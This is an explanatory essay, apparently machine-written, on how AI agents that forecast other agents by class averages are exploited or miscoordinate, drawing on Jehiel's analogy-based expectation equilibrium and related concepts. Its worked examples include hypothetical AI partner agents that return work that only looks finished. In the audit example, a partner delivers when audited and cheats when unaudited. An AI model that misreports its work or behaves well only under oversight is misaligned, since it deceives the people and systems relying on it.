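# Coarse opponent classes in multi-agent AI: exploitation, miscoordination and the effect of probing

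## What it means to sort opponents into classes

An AI agent that works among other AI systems has to forecast what they will do, because the results of its choices depend on theirs. It can forecast each system's behavior from that system's record. It can also sort the systems into a few classes, learn how each class behaves on average, and treat every member as average.

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a large job into tasks and hands them to other AI systems. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists the choices open to an agent in this position: do the task itself, or pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, an agent with which it has established trust, or an agent it has never worked with. Suppose that several hundred outside systems offer their services and that the orchestrator will use most of them once or twice. Instead of keeping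 a record of each system, it records the share of jobs that each of three classes finished properly: 95% for its own developer's models, 80% for commercial coding agents and 60% for unlisted agents. When an unfamiliar commercial coding agent offers to take a job, the orchestrator puts the chance of delivery at 80%. The accuracy of that estimate can matter a good deal, because *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that in such workflows one agent's errors may become another agent's input without any human inspecting them.

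The vocabulary comes from economics. Philippe Jehiel, in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, calls a set of situations that a player pools together an *analogy class*, and the player's full division of situations into these classes an *analogy partition*. The orchestrator's partition has three classes. The 80% is a *class average*, the frequency of an action across a class, used as the forecast for every member. A *coarse agent* forecasts by class average, while a *fine agent* forecasts each opponent separately and correctly. A class average is *calibrated* when it matches the behaviour of the class as a whole. A class can also pool situations, so using one reliability figure for a single system's coding, translation and bookkeeping is coarse in the same sense.

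Labelling opponents is an old technique in AI. The 2017 survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* covers programs that watch an opponent play, label its style "aggressive" or "defensive", and feed the label into if-then rules. The orchestrator instead labels a system by its origin, before seeing it do anything.

### The basic concepts

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. An "opponent" is any other player, even one with the same interests. The definitions below follow the standard textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009).

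A *strategy* is a player's way of choosing an action, such as always driving on the left. A *mixed strategy* chooses at random with fixed probabilities, as when a footballer is equally likely to shoot each penalty to the left or the right. The value of a mixed strategy is its expected payoff, which is the average payoff over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

A *best response* is the strategy with the highest expected payoff given what the other players do. If oncoming drivers keep left, the best response is to keep left. An agent rarely knows what the others will do, so it responds to a forecast. When that forecast is the average behavior of a class of opponents, the best response to it may be a poor response to the particular member the agent meets.

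A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Everyone driving on the left is one equilibrium, and everyone driving on the right is another.

The *security level* is the highest expected payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the others do. In Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. A player who shows heads half the time, at random, breaks even on average against any opponent. No strategy guarantees more, so the security level is 0.

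### The reliance game

The orchestrator's decision about an unfamiliar system reduces to a small game. Relying on a partner pays 1 if the partner delivers and −3 if it cheats, for instance by returning work that looks finished and later has to be redone. Declining pays 0. If *p* is the chance that the partner delivers, relying has an expected payoff of

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−3) = 4*p* − 3,

which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 75%. The security level is 0, since an agent that declines gets 0 from any partner.

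The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, gives the rule for any stakes. Placing trust, like placing a bet, is worthwhile when P/(1 − P) is greater than L/G, where P is the chance that the other party is trustworthy, L the potential loss and G the potential gain. With a gain of 1, the odds must be better than three to one (the 75% again) if the loss is 3, and better than nine to one (90%) if the loss is 9. Tomašev and colleagues separate the forecast from the threshold. They treat an agent's reputation as its public record, and trust as a private threshold that the delegator sets for the task. A delegator might accept an 80% record for a draft but require a much higher one for a payment.

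The reliance game leaves the partner's payoffs open so that it can cover partners that deliver or cheat out of fixed habit as well as partners that calculate. The economist David Kreps's trust game, as James (2001) describes it in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, specifies those payoffs. One player decides whether to trust, and the other, if trusted, decides whether to honour or abuse that trust. In a single encounter the trusted player does better by abusing it, and a first player who sees this will not trust.

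The first case is a class of systems with fixed habits, in which 80% always deliver and 20% always cheat. A coarse agent forecasts an 80% chance of delivery for every member, which is above the threshold, so it relies on all of them. Over 100 encounters it gains 80 from the systems that deliver and loses 60 to those that cheat, for a net gain of 0.2 per encounter. A fine agent relies only on the systems that deliver and earns 0.8 per encounter. The coarse agent's forecast is perfectly calibrated for the class but wrong for every member, because each system delivers either always or never.

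The same 80% could describe a different class, in which every member delivers on four jobs out of five and nobody can predict which job will fail. A fine agent has nothing more to learn about these members, so it also earns 0.2. Knowing that a coarse agent is calibrated is therefore not enough to work out how much it is giving up. The table compares these two classes with two others.

| Make-up of the class | Class average | Coarse agent earns | Fine agent earns | Difference |
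|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% always deliver, 20% always cheat | 80% | 0.2 (relies on all) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Every member delivers 80% of the time | 80% | 0.2 (relies on all) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Half deliver 78% of the time, half 90% | 84% | 0.36 (relies on all) | 0.36 | 0 |
| 70% always deliver, 30% always cheat | 70% | 0 (declines all) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The members of the third class differ, but all are above 75%, so a fine agent would still treat them alike. Variation within a class hurts the agent only if members lie on both sides of the threshold.

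With the last class, the coarse agent makes the opposite error to the one it makes with the first. It turns away partners that would have served it well. Coleman describes a human case, in which nearly all of the hundred or so artisans making musical instruments around Nuremberg stopped taking apprentices. Many had had painful experiences, and they had come to distrust the young "as a class". Young people who would have completed an apprenticeship lost the chance along with the rest.

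Suppose a share *q* of a class always delivers and the rest always cheat. A fine agent earns *q*. A coarse agent earns 4*q* − 3 if *q* is above 75% and nothing otherwise. The difference between them is 3(1 − *q*) above the threshold and *q* below it, and it peaks at 0.75 when *q* is exactly 75%. The difference is small when nearly all members deliver or nearly all cheat, because the coarse agent then makes few mistakes.

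### Misprediction loss, exploitation and miscoordination

The differences in the table are *misprediction losses*, the payoffs that a coarse agent gives up compared with a fine agent. These losses can occur without anyone intending them. The cheats in the first class, for example, would cheat everyone else even if the coarse agent did not exist. Misprediction loss is related to regret, which in game theory is the gap between the payoff an agent got and the payoff it would have got from the best response to what the others actually did. In the first class, the coarse agent's regret is 3 with each cheat and 0 with each reliable partner, which averages to 0.6, the same as its misprediction loss.

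*Exploitation* requires an opponent that adapts to the agent. *Exploitability* measures how far an opponent who knows an agent's strategy can push the agent's payoff below its security level. Relying on every member of a class has an exploitability of 3, because a member that knows the agent's strategy can cheat and leave the agent with −3, when declining would have guaranteed 0. In the class where 80% always deliver, the coarse agent is exploitable but is not being exploited, and it averages 0.2, which is above its security level. Exploitation occurs when a system cheats because it has worked out that the agent will judge it by its class's record.

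*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026), a paper on poker, defines exploitability from the opponent's side, as the extra payoff an opponent can get, relative to equilibrium, by responding optimally to the strategy. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the two definitions agree because each player's equilibrium payoff is also its security level. For example, a player of Matching Pennies who shows heads 60% of the time loses an average of 0.2 per round to an opponent who has noticed. In other games the definitions can differ, since an opponent may gain without pushing the agent below its security level.

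Lowering exploitability can raise misprediction loss. An agent that declines every partner has an exploitability of zero, but in the class where 80% always deliver, it gives up 0.8 per encounter, more than the coarse agent does. Caen and colleagues describe the general trade-off. Equilibrium play is safe but earns less than it could against weak opponents, while a best response to a model of the opponent earns the most if the model is right and can be highly exploitable if it is wrong. A coarse agent always plays a best response to a model that is a class average.

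*Miscoordination* occurs when agents who would gain from matching their actions fail to match them. It requires no adversary or conflict of interest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on how systems of several AI agents can fail, distinguishes it from conflict, in which the agents' objectives differ, and from collusion, in which they cooperate when they ought to compete. In the usual example, two drivers who meet on a road get 1 each if both keep right or both keep left, and 0 each otherwise. Suppose 60% of the drivers in a class always keep right and 40% always keep left. A coarse agent keeps right with all of them and earns 0.6 on average, while a fine agent would earn 1. The coarse agent's misprediction loss is therefore 0.4. The oncoming driver loses too, so nobody profits from the mistake.

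Better forecasts would fix that case, but miscoordination can also happen when all the forecasts are right. If two drivers each toss a coin to choose a side of the road, and each knows that the other is doing so, they are in a Nash equilibrium. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, yet they fail to match half the time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* attributes the difficulty to the number of good solutions. In a two-player zero-sum game, a designer can build an equilibrium strategy that guarantees at least a certain payoff whatever the other player does. Games of common interest often have many solutions that work well when all the agents use the same one but badly when they use different ones, so two agents that are each competent on their own can still fail together.

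### Why an agent would lump opponents at all

The most obvious reason to sort opponents into classes is a shortage of evidence about each one. Suppose a partner truly delivers 80% of the time and the agent has seen it do four jobs. There is an 18% chance that two or more went wrong, in which case an agent going by that record alone would turn away a partner worth having. A partner that delivers only 60% of the time has a 13% chance of a perfect record over four jobs, and the same agent would then rely on it. For the 80% partner, the typical sampling error with four jobs is 20 percentage points. Pooling 400 jobs from a class whose members all deliver 80% of the time reduces it to 2 points.

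Statisticians call this the trade-off between bias and variance. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, describe it for an orchestrator that has to judge many language-model agents on several skills. A separate estimate for every agent and skill is unbiased, but it is very noisy when the agent has attempted that skill only a few times. A single score per agent, pooled over all skills, is steadier but misleading when agents specialise. Partial pooling is a compromise that uses an agent's record on related skills but gives it less weight than the record on the skill in question. Xia and Wang pool across the skills of one agent, whereas the orchestrator with three figures pools across agents, but the trade-off is the same.

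Pooling is not always the better choice. If each partner either always delivers or always cheats, and the agent knows this, one earlier job with a partner shows which kind it is. The agent then needs a class average only for partners it has never met. Even with a new partner, the agent may be able to use *probing*, which means learning about an opponent outside the interaction itself, by querying it, running a copy of it or reading its code.

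Memory is limited too. Keeping a separate record for every system in every kind of task would require as many entries as the number of systems multiplied by the number of kinds of task, and most entries would stay empty or nearly so. Rare cases least justify a separate entry. In the model presented in *A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making* (Fryer and Jackson, 2008), less frequent types of experience tend to be lumped together in coarse categories, which makes predictions about them less accurate.

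Sometimes an agent has to use coarse classes because the records it receives are already aggregated. A marketplace may publish one score for all of a vendor's products, and a buyer cannot recover the individual histories from that score. Jehiel treats this as one of three interpretations of a coarse partition. In the other two, the partition reflects what a player finds salient, or the player simplifies deliberately to learn faster. Jehiel adds that some pooling is unavoidable in any case, since nobody meets exactly the same situation twice. His analogy-based expectation equilibrium describes a steady state in which every player best-responds to class averages, and those averages are correct given how everyone behaves.

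## The equilibrium in which players respond to class averages

An analogy-based expectation equilibrium (ABEE) relaxes one requirement of Nash equilibrium, so that players' forecasts have to be right only on average across each class. Jehiel's definition starts with the partition and ends with the condition that makes the averages correct.

### The partition, the forecast and the response

Each player sorts *contingencies* into classes. A contingency specifies who is about to act, what private information the players have, and what has happened so far. For the orchestrator, one contingency might be that a particular coding agent, which knows the job is harder than it looks, now has to choose between delivering and cheating. A class can combine any contingencies that offer the same actions, a restriction needed because averaging requires a common list of actions.

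The player has one forecast for each class, which gives a probability to every action. In the reliance game, the forecast is a single number, the probability of delivery. The player best-responds, assuming that whoever moves at any contingency in the class acts with those probabilities.

That assumption needs justifying, because a player who knows only that a class delivers 80% of the time could explain the figure in many ways. Perhaps four members in five always deliver, or perhaps all of them deliver on easy jobs and cheat on hard ones. Jehiel justifies the assumption by its simplicity. A machine that represents the others' behavior needs only one internal state per class if everyone in the class behaves alike, and more for any other pattern. Jehiel also considers the principle of insufficient reason, under which a player with no grounds for a more specific belief spreads probability as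 evenly as possible. In some games this gives the same forecast, but in games with several stages it can give a different and much more complicated one.

A player with coarse forecasts can still tailor its actions, because it knows its own payoffs and the situation it is in. Given the same 80% forecast, it can trust an agent with a draft but not with a payment.

### Making the average correct

The remaining step ties the forecasts to behavior. For a class α, the forecast β(α) must satisfy

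β(α) = Σ *P*(*c*) × σ(*c*) ÷ Σ *P*(*c*),

where both sums run over the contingencies *c* in the class. *P*(*c*) is the probability that play reaches *c*, and σ(*c*) gives the probabilities with which the player who moves there chooses each action. Jehiel explains the formula through a statistician who watches many plays of the game and tallies the actions in each class. A contingency that comes up often contributes many observations to the tally, and a rare one contributes few.

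Suppose a class contains two coding agents, A and B, and the orchestrator relies on both.

| | Share of encounters | Delivers | Forecast | Payoff from relying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 90% | 86.5% | 0.6 |
| Agent B | 5% | 20% | 86.5% | −2.2 |

The class average is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% = 86.5%. This is 3.5 points too low for A and 66.5 points too high for B, so it is much less accurate for the rare opponent. The orchestrator keeps relying on B and loses 2.2 each time, but because B is rare, this lowers its average payoff by only 0.11 per encounter. If the orchestrator met the two equally often, the average would be 55%, and it would turn both away, giving up the 0.6 that A offers even though neither agent had changed.

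Jehiel uses the same effect to explain why people make generous offers in ultimatum games, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or reject. In ordinary bargaining, the responder can reject a stingy offer and make a counter-offer. If ordinary bargaining is much more common and proposers pool the two games, they expect responders to reject stingy offers in the ultimatum game too, so they offer a balanced split in both. Economists usually attribute generous ultimatum offers to a concern for fairness. Jehiel's model shows that pooling would be enough to produce them, but not how much of the generosity it accounts for.

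The weights *P*(*c*) can also depend on the player's own choices. Jehiel gives a two-stage example of this, restated here with numbers for the reliance game. An orchestrator must hand over a job and chooses whether to audit the result. The partner sees this choice, delivers if there will be an audit, and cheats otherwise. Without an audit, the orchestrator gets 1 from delivery and −3 from cheating. An audit lowers the orchestrator's payoff by 0.5 but catches any cheating in time, so the orchestrator gets 0.5 from delivery and −0.5 from cheating. The orchestrator pools the partner's behavior on audited and unaudited jobs.

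The orchestrator can't settle on always auditing or never auditing. If it always audits, its records show perfect delivery, so auditing looks like a waste of 0.5, and if it never audits, they show constant cheating, so auditing looks essential. In the only ABEE, it audits five jobs in six, which makes the average delivery rate 5/6. At that forecast, both choices appear to yield 1/3. In fact, audited jobs yield 0.5 and unaudited ones −3, so the orchestrator averages about −0.08. A fine agent would audit every time and earn 0.5, but the coarse agent's records, though accurate, don't show that its audits cause the good behavior.

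If an agent never deals with a class, it generates no observations of that class, and the formula would divide zero by zero. Jehiel handles this by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes, so that every contingency sometimes arises, and by letting the chance of a mistake shrink towards zero. Every finite game then has at least one ABEE, whatever the partitions. If each contingency has its own class, the ABEE are Nash equilibria.

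### Different things to pool

Pooling different kinds of contingency leads to different mistakes. In the original version, which Jehiel presented in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium* (2001, published 2005), players pool the points in a game at which other players move. One application is the centipede game, in which two players alternate, each either taking the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or passing, which lets the pot grow. Each wants to take just before the other does. Fully rational players, reasoning backwards from the last turn, conclude that the first player should take at once.

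Suppose that each player knows only how often the other passes overall. The game then cannot end midway. If one player always took at some middle turn, the other would only ever have passed, so the taker would expect another pass and do better to wait. Play therefore stops either at the start or near the end. Such a player knows the opponent's average behavior but misjudges when the opponent will stop cooperating.

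A player can instead pool *different opponents*, as the orchestrator that keeps three reliability figures does. Jehiel's example is an auction site that publishes past bids without describing the bidders. A strong bidder who faces a weak one prepares for a rival of average strength and bids more than necessary. With two bidders, the seller earns more than in a second-price auction (where the winner pays the losing bid), and the item still goes to the bidder who values it most.

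In *Revisiting Games of Incomplete Information with Analogy-Based Expectations* (Jehiel and Koessler, 2008), players pool *states*, and a state includes what the opponent privately knows. Suppose used cars sell at a fixed price of 5. Half of the owners have a car worth 10 to a buyer and refuse to sell. The other half have a car worth 2 and agree. A buyer who pools the two kinds of owner knows that half of them will sell, but not that these are the ones with bad cars. The buyer therefore values a car at the average of 6 and expects to gain 1 on each purchase, but loses 3.

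Finally, a player can pool whole games and expect the opponent to play the average across them. Suppose two games are equally common. In the first, action *a* pays 2 whatever the opponent does, while *b* pays 3 against *a* and 0 against *b*. The second is the same with the labels swapped. If everyone plays *a* in the first game and *b* in the second, the pooled record shows each action half the time. Based on that record, *b* appears to pay 1.5 in the first game, less than the 2 from *a*, so everyone stays with *a*. But the opponent in that game always plays *a*, so switching to *b* would pay 3. The players know which game they are in and act differently in each, but they use the same pooled forecast in both games, and it is wrong for each.

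An agent can make one of these mistakes without the others. The orchestrator with the audits had a complete record of a single partner and didn't combine it with data on any other, but it forecast badly because it pooled across situations. Another orchestrator might separate audited jobs from unaudited ones but use one figure for all vendors.

### One average for the other group

The Outgroup Homogeneity Equilibrium is the closest formal match to lumping opponents together. *Coarse Agents and Intergroup Phenomena* (Weber, 2026) defines it for players who belong to two groups and meet in fixed pairs. The name comes from the outgroup homogeneity effect in social psychology, which is people's tendency to see less variety in other groups than in their own. Weber cites an experiment with three campus sororities, in which members judged their own sorority to be more varied than outsiders did. The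 strength of the effect varies between settings, and Weber models an extreme form of it.

Each player knows exactly who its partner is and observes every characteristic of the partner that affects its payoff. If the partner belongs to the player's own group, the forecast equals that partner's actual behavior. If the partner belongs to the other group, *G*, the forecast is

σ̄(*G*) = (1 ÷ |*G*|) × Σ σ(*j*),

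where |*G*| is the number of members, σ(*j*) is the behavior of member *j*, and the sum runs over all of them. In equilibrium, everyone best-responds to forecasts that satisfy these two rules. Weber's illustration is an engineer who is about to review a design with a colleague from another department. The engineer knows the colleague's name and specialty, but the available records give only the average time that people in that department spend preparing.

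The average includes members whom the player cannot meet. Suppose the other group has four AI agents. Two work only with each other and always deliver, while the other two work with outsiders and deliver 60% of the time. The group average is 80%, so an outsider paired with one of the less reliable agents relies on it and loses 0.6 per encounter on average. Changing who works with whom can therefore change what a player expects from a partner it already had. This effect is the source of Weber's results on coordination and teams.

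In a game with finitely many actions and fixed pairs, this equilibrium is an ABEE in which each player puts every other member of its own group in a separate class and the whole other group in one class. Each player acts once, so weighting members equally is the same as weighting contingencies by frequency. The two weightings can differ when some members act more often than others. For example, a model that handles a million jobs and one that handles a hundred count equally in an average over models, but the busier model dominates an average over jobs.

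Weber also shows when a player who ignores a partner's identity behaves like one who does not know it. Suppose the groups are the same size, every pair crosses the group boundary, and a partner's characteristics affect a player only through the partner's actions. The equilibria are then identical to those of a game in which chance forms the pairs and each player learns only the partner's group, so an observer cannot tell the two games apart from the choices alone. The equivalence can fail when some members work within their own group, because those members still count towards the average that outsiders use.

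### Where the averages and the classes come from

Jehiel describes a learning process whose steady states are exactly the ABEE, so players don't have to work one out by reasoning. Each person in a large population plays once. A newcomer receives the frequencies of past actions in each class, best-responds to them, and adds new data for the next generation. Newcomers need to know their own payoffs, the rules of the game, how common each kind of private information is, and the class averages. They don't need to know what other players want or how they reason.

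The argument identifies the steady states but does not show that play will reach one. In Weber's version, each generation sees separate records for its own group and a pooled record for the other, and small random differences in payoffs decide close choices. As those differences shrink, any limit of the stable patterns is an Outgroup Homogeneity Equilibrium. Weber does not prove that learning converges either, and gives an example of an equilibrium that the process never selects.

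Jehiel's three motives for a coarse partition (coarse feedback, salience and simplification) each fit this story differently and have different remedies. When the feedback itself is coarse, the partition is part of the environment and whoever publishes the records controls it, so a buyer misled by it needs better records. Jehiel shows that an auctioneer who chooses both the auction rules and how to aggregate past bids can always earn strictly more than in the auction that would be optimal with fully rational bidders.

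Better records may not help when players form classes based on what is salient to them. Jehiel uses salience to model the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by who they are and to neglect the situation. A player with this bias sorts behavior by the kind of person and averages over situations, even if the data describe both. When the motive is simplification, the player could use every detail but chooses to estimate fewer quantities. The theory is least complete for this motive, since it has to explain which details the player drops. One approach uses clustering methods from machine learning.

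Huck, Jehiel and Rutter (2011) ran an experiment that tested the first motive and touched on the third. Subjects played two games equally often and received feedback on how people in the opposing role had acted. Some saw this feedback pooled across the two games, and others saw it separately for each game. Jehiel reports that behavior largely matched ABEE. In further treatments, subjects received raw data that were hard to process, and in some cases they relied on statistics they had pooled themselves. The experiment had only two games to pool, so it could not show which classes people form when many are possible.

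### What other equilibrium concepts let a player get wrong

Several other concepts describe players who respond sensibly to imperfect beliefs. They differ in which errors can survive in equilibrium.

| Concept | What a player can get wrong | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Nash, shared correct prior | Which type it is facing | How common each type is and how each behaves |
| Bayesian Nash, subjective priors | How common each type is | How each type behaves |
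| Fully cursed | How opponents' actions depend on their private information | How often opponents take each action, given what the player itself knows |
| Self-confirming | Anything its feedback does not contradict | The frequencies of what it observes |
| Berk-Nash | Anything that its set of possible models excludes | The choice of the best-fitting model in that set |
| ABEE | Differences within a class | The average of each class |
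| Outgroup Homogeneity | Differences among members of the other group | That group's average, and each partner in its own group |

*Bayesian Nash equilibrium* extends Nash equilibrium to players with private information. In such an equilibrium, an orchestrator may not know whether the system it is dealing with is reliable, but it knows what share of systems are reliable and how each type behaves. In the variant with subjective priors, it still knows how each type behaves but can be wrong about the shares. Jehiel finds this combination hard to justify, since a player with enough data to learn each type's behavior would normally have enough to learn how common the types are.

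Eyster and Rabin (2005) introduced *cursed equilibrium*, which describes the used-car buyer's mistake. A fully cursed player treats opponents' actions as unrelated to their private information. Miettinen (2009) explains in *The Partially Cursed and the Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium* that fully cursed equilibrium is the ABEE in which a player's classes coincide with what the player can observe when choosing. A *partially* cursed player mixes the two beliefs, giving weight χ to the average and 1 − χ to the truth. With the numbers above, the buyer purchases the car only if χ exceeds 0.75. Eyster and Rabin found that any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted all the experiments they analyzed better than Bayesian Nash equilibrium did.

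Miettinen proves that every partially cursed equilibrium is also an ABEE of a game with additional states that do not affect payoffs. In some of these states the player's records distinguish the opponent's types, and in the rest they pool them. Jehiel accepts the proof but objects that the construction matches no natural form of feedback. A partially cursed agent shifts every forecast towards the average, whereas an ABEE agent ignores differences within a class but takes full account of differences between classes.

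A *self-confirming equilibrium* allows any belief that the player's observations do not contradict. Suppose an orchestrator believes that unlisted agents deliver 50% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. It declines them all, so it never sees evidence that it is wrong. Pooled records also allow many beliefs, since different mixtures of members can produce the same 80% average. For games with private information, Jehiel and Miettinen both treat ABEE as a special case of self-confirming equilibrium, in which the player adopts the simplest belief that fits the pooled record. This restriction makes ABEE easier to refute. A Nash equilibrium need not be an ABEE, although it is always self-confirming, whatever the feedback.

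In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, a player's error comes from the set of models it considers. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) gives each player a set of possible models that may not include the true one. The player settles on the models closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the average, over what actually happens, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability. If an orchestrator is certain that all members of a class deliver at the same rate, the best-fitting rate is the class average. It will settle on 80% even if every failure in its log came from the same fifth of the systems.

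Esponda and Pouzo prove that when players observe others' actions and the state perfectly but are certain that behavior depends only on the class, the Berk-Nash equilibria are exactly the ABEE. The same behavior can therefore come from a lack of detailed records or from a fixed belief that the details do not matter, and detailed records would correct only the former. Berk-Nash equilibrium also covers errors unrelated to opponent classes. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor criticizes students after unusually poor performances, sees them do better next time, and concludes that criticism works, when the improvement is only a return to the average.

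Jehiel's main objection to subjective priors and Berk-Nash equilibrium is that an analyst who can freely choose the players' beliefs or models can explain almost any behavior. He concedes that ABEE raises a similar worry, since different partitions lead to different predictions. His answer is strongest when the records determine the partition. Otherwise, anyone testing the theory has to specify the classes before looking at the behavior.

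### Three conditions to test on AI agents

An experimenter can test whether an agent treats commercial coding systems as one class by showing it two of them, one that delivered on 19 of its last 20 jobs and one that delivered on 8, and asking how likely each is to deliver next time. An agent that treats them as one class gives the same figure for both. The experimenter can also change one system's record and check whether the forecast for the other moves. A small movement would indicate partial pooling, which is often sound statistical practice, but an ABEE requires the two forecasts to be identical. The agent must be able to see which system it faces and what that system has done, because otherwise identical forecasts may only reflect missing information, as in Weber's equivalence result.

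The shared forecast has to be calibrated, meaning that it matches the average record of the class. For agents A and B above, the correct figure is 86.5%. An agent that answers 55% is weighting the two systems equally instead of by how often it meets each. An agent that answers 30% because it distrusts commercial systems in general has a stereotype, and its behavior falls outside the theory even though it uses one forecast for everyone. Comparing the forecast with the record is meaningful only once behavior has settled, because if the systems have recently changed, an agent can report the past average accurately and still be wrong about the present one.

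*A best response to the average.* If an agent gains 1 from delivery and forecasts an 80% chance of it, the agent should rely on its partner when the loss from a failure is below 4 and decline when it is above 4. The experimenter can raise the loss in steps to find where the agent stops relying. If an agent that maximizes its expected payoff stops at a loss of *L*, its implied forecast is *L* ÷ (1 + *L*), which the experimenter can compare with the forecast it stated. An agent that says 80% but stops relying at a loss of 2 is acting as if the chance were 67%, so either it is cautious about losses or its stated forecast is not the one that guides its choices.

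## How classes form, and when they fail to settle

An ABEE takes each player's classes as given. That fits a buyer who receives one pooled score from a marketplace, but an agent with detailed records can choose its own classes. Jehiel and Weber (2025), in *Endogenous Clustering and Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium*, assume it chooses the classes that predict best. The classes can then keep changing, because they determine how the agent acts, other agents react, and their reactions become the data it sorts next.

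### Sorting opponents by what they did

Jehiel and Weber consider players who meet in many different games. In each period, a player sorts all the games into at most *K* classes by how opponents acted in them during the previous period. The player then learns which game it is in, expects its opponent to act according to the average for that game's class, and plays a best response. Players use these responses to sort the games in the next period. The same method sorts opponents, because a game against a different kind of opponent counts as a different game.

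*K* is small and fixed because it represents a limit on memory. The player must also sort the records before it knows which game is coming, since otherwise it could look up the record for that game. An AI agent would be in this position if it condensed its logs into a few lines of notes and could later consult only those notes.

The player wants the partition that minimizes the average prediction error,

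*E* = Σ *p*(*ω*) × *d*(*σ*(*ω*), *β*(*ω*)),

where the sum runs over all games *ω*. Here *p*(*ω*) is how often the game occurs, *σ*(*ω*) is how the opponent behaves in it, *β*(*ω*) is the average of the class that contains it, and *d* measures how far apart the two are. When the forecast is a single probability, such as the chance of delivery, *d* can be the squared difference, and *E* is then the variance within classes. Jehiel and Weber also consider the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

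Suppose an orchestrator can store only two figures and deals with three vendors. Vendor A's systems never deliver and make up 40% of the orchestrator's encounters. Vendor B's always deliver and make up another 40%. Vendor C's deliver on 55% of jobs and make up the remaining 20%.

| Classes | Forecast for C | Prediction error *E* |
|---|---|---|
| A with C, B alone | 18% | 0.040 |
| B with C, A alone | 85% | 0.027 |
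| A with B, C alone | 55% | 0.200 |

The best choice is to put C with B. Jehiel and Weber call a partition with the lowest possible error *globally clustered*. With many games, finding such a partition is computationally hard, so practitioners use the K-means algorithm. It starts with *K* guesses, assigns each game to the nearest guess, replaces each guess with the average of the games assigned to it, and repeats until nothing changes.

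K-means can stop too early. If the orchestrator starts from guesses of 20% and 100%, C's 55% is closer to 20%, so C joins A. The averages become 18% and 100%, C is still closer to its own class's average, and the algorithm stops with an error of 0.040. This partition is only *locally clustered*, meaning that every game is at least as close to its own class's average as to any other's. A globally clustered partition also meets this condition. Two agents with the same records and algorithm can therefore form different classes if they start from different guesses.

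In a *clustered ABEE*, the players' strategies form an ABEE given their partitions, and each partition is clustered given how the opponents behave. Finding such an equilibrium is an ordinary clustering problem when the opponents act from fixed habit, as the three vendors do, but it is harder when they react.

### Partitions that reinforce or undo themselves

A partition is *self-attractive* if the behavior it produces leads the players to choose the same partition again. It is *self-repelling* if that behavior leads them to move at least one game to another class. Jehiel and Weber show that the difference can depend on whether players raise or lower their own action when their forecast is higher.

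Two firms that compete on price are an example of raising. Suppose they meet in many markets, and that the strength of competition between their products, *s*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each firm's best price is 1 + 0.8 × *s* × the price it expects from its rival. The firms use two classes, one for markets with *s* below 0.5 and one for the rest, and the average prices in these classes are 1.25 and 2.5. A market right on the dividing line fits whichever class the firms put it in. If they put it in the low class, they expect 1.25 and charge 1.5, which is closer to 1.25 than to 2.5. If they put it in the high class, they expect 2.5 and charge 2, which is closer to 2.5.

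A dividing line at 0.7 would also sustain itself. A market with *s* = 0.6 would then fall in the low class, and its price would be 1.67 instead of 2.2. Two industries with identical conditions could therefore settle on different classes and different prices. The same thing happens in Jehiel and Weber's version of a beauty contest, in which players want to match each other's actions.

If the firms choose quantities instead, each wants to produce less when it expects its rival to produce more. Suppose the best quantity is 1 − 0.8 × *s* × the expected quantity, and the line between weak and strong competition is again at 0.5. The average quantity is then 0.83 in weak markets and 0.63 in strong ones. If the firms class the borderline market as weak, each expects its rival to produce 0.83 and produces 0.67, which is closer to the average for strong markets. If they class it as strong, each expects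 0.63 and produces 0.75, which is closer to the average for weak markets. Jehiel and Weber prove that in such a family of games, no division of the range into intervals can last if both firms use it.

### The monitoring game

In Jehiel and Weber's monitoring game, an employer decides whether to check a worker, and the worker decides whether to make an effort. Neither sees the other's choice first. The employer can see which of three types the worker is. With illustrative numbers, the types are:

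- type *a*, 40% of workers, who never work;
- type *b*, 40% of workers, who always work;
- type *c*, 20% of workers, who work only if the chance of a check is above 30%.

Employers prefer to check when they think a worker is less than 60% likely to work. With a separate class for each type, employers and workers would reach the Nash equilibrium, in which employers always check *a*, never check *b* and check *c* 30% of the time, while *c* works 60% of the time. At those rates, *c* is indifferent about working and employers are indifferent about checking *c*.

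Now give the employers only two classes, and suppose that they all use the same partition.

| Employers' classes | Forecast of effort in the shared class | Employers' response | Resulting effort of *c* | Type that now fits better elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* with *c*, *b* alone | at most 33% | check *a* and *c* | 100% | *c* fits with *b* |
| *b* with *c*, *a* alone | at least 67% | check neither *b* nor *c* | 0% | *c* fits with *a* |
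| *a* with *b*, *c* alone | 50% | check *a* and *b*, sometimes *c* | 60% | *b* fits with *c* |

When employers group *c* with *a*, the class contains twice as many *a* workers as *c* workers, so employers forecast that at most one third of the class will work, even if every *c* does. They therefore check the whole class. Type *c* responds by working all the time, which makes its record identical to *b*'s, and employers group it with *b* at the next sorting.

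The forecast for that class is at least two thirds even if no *c* works, so employers stop checking. Type *c* then stops working, its record becomes identical to that of *a*, and employers move it back. If all employers reclassify at the same time and type *c* adjusts quickly, this cycle repeats indefinitely.

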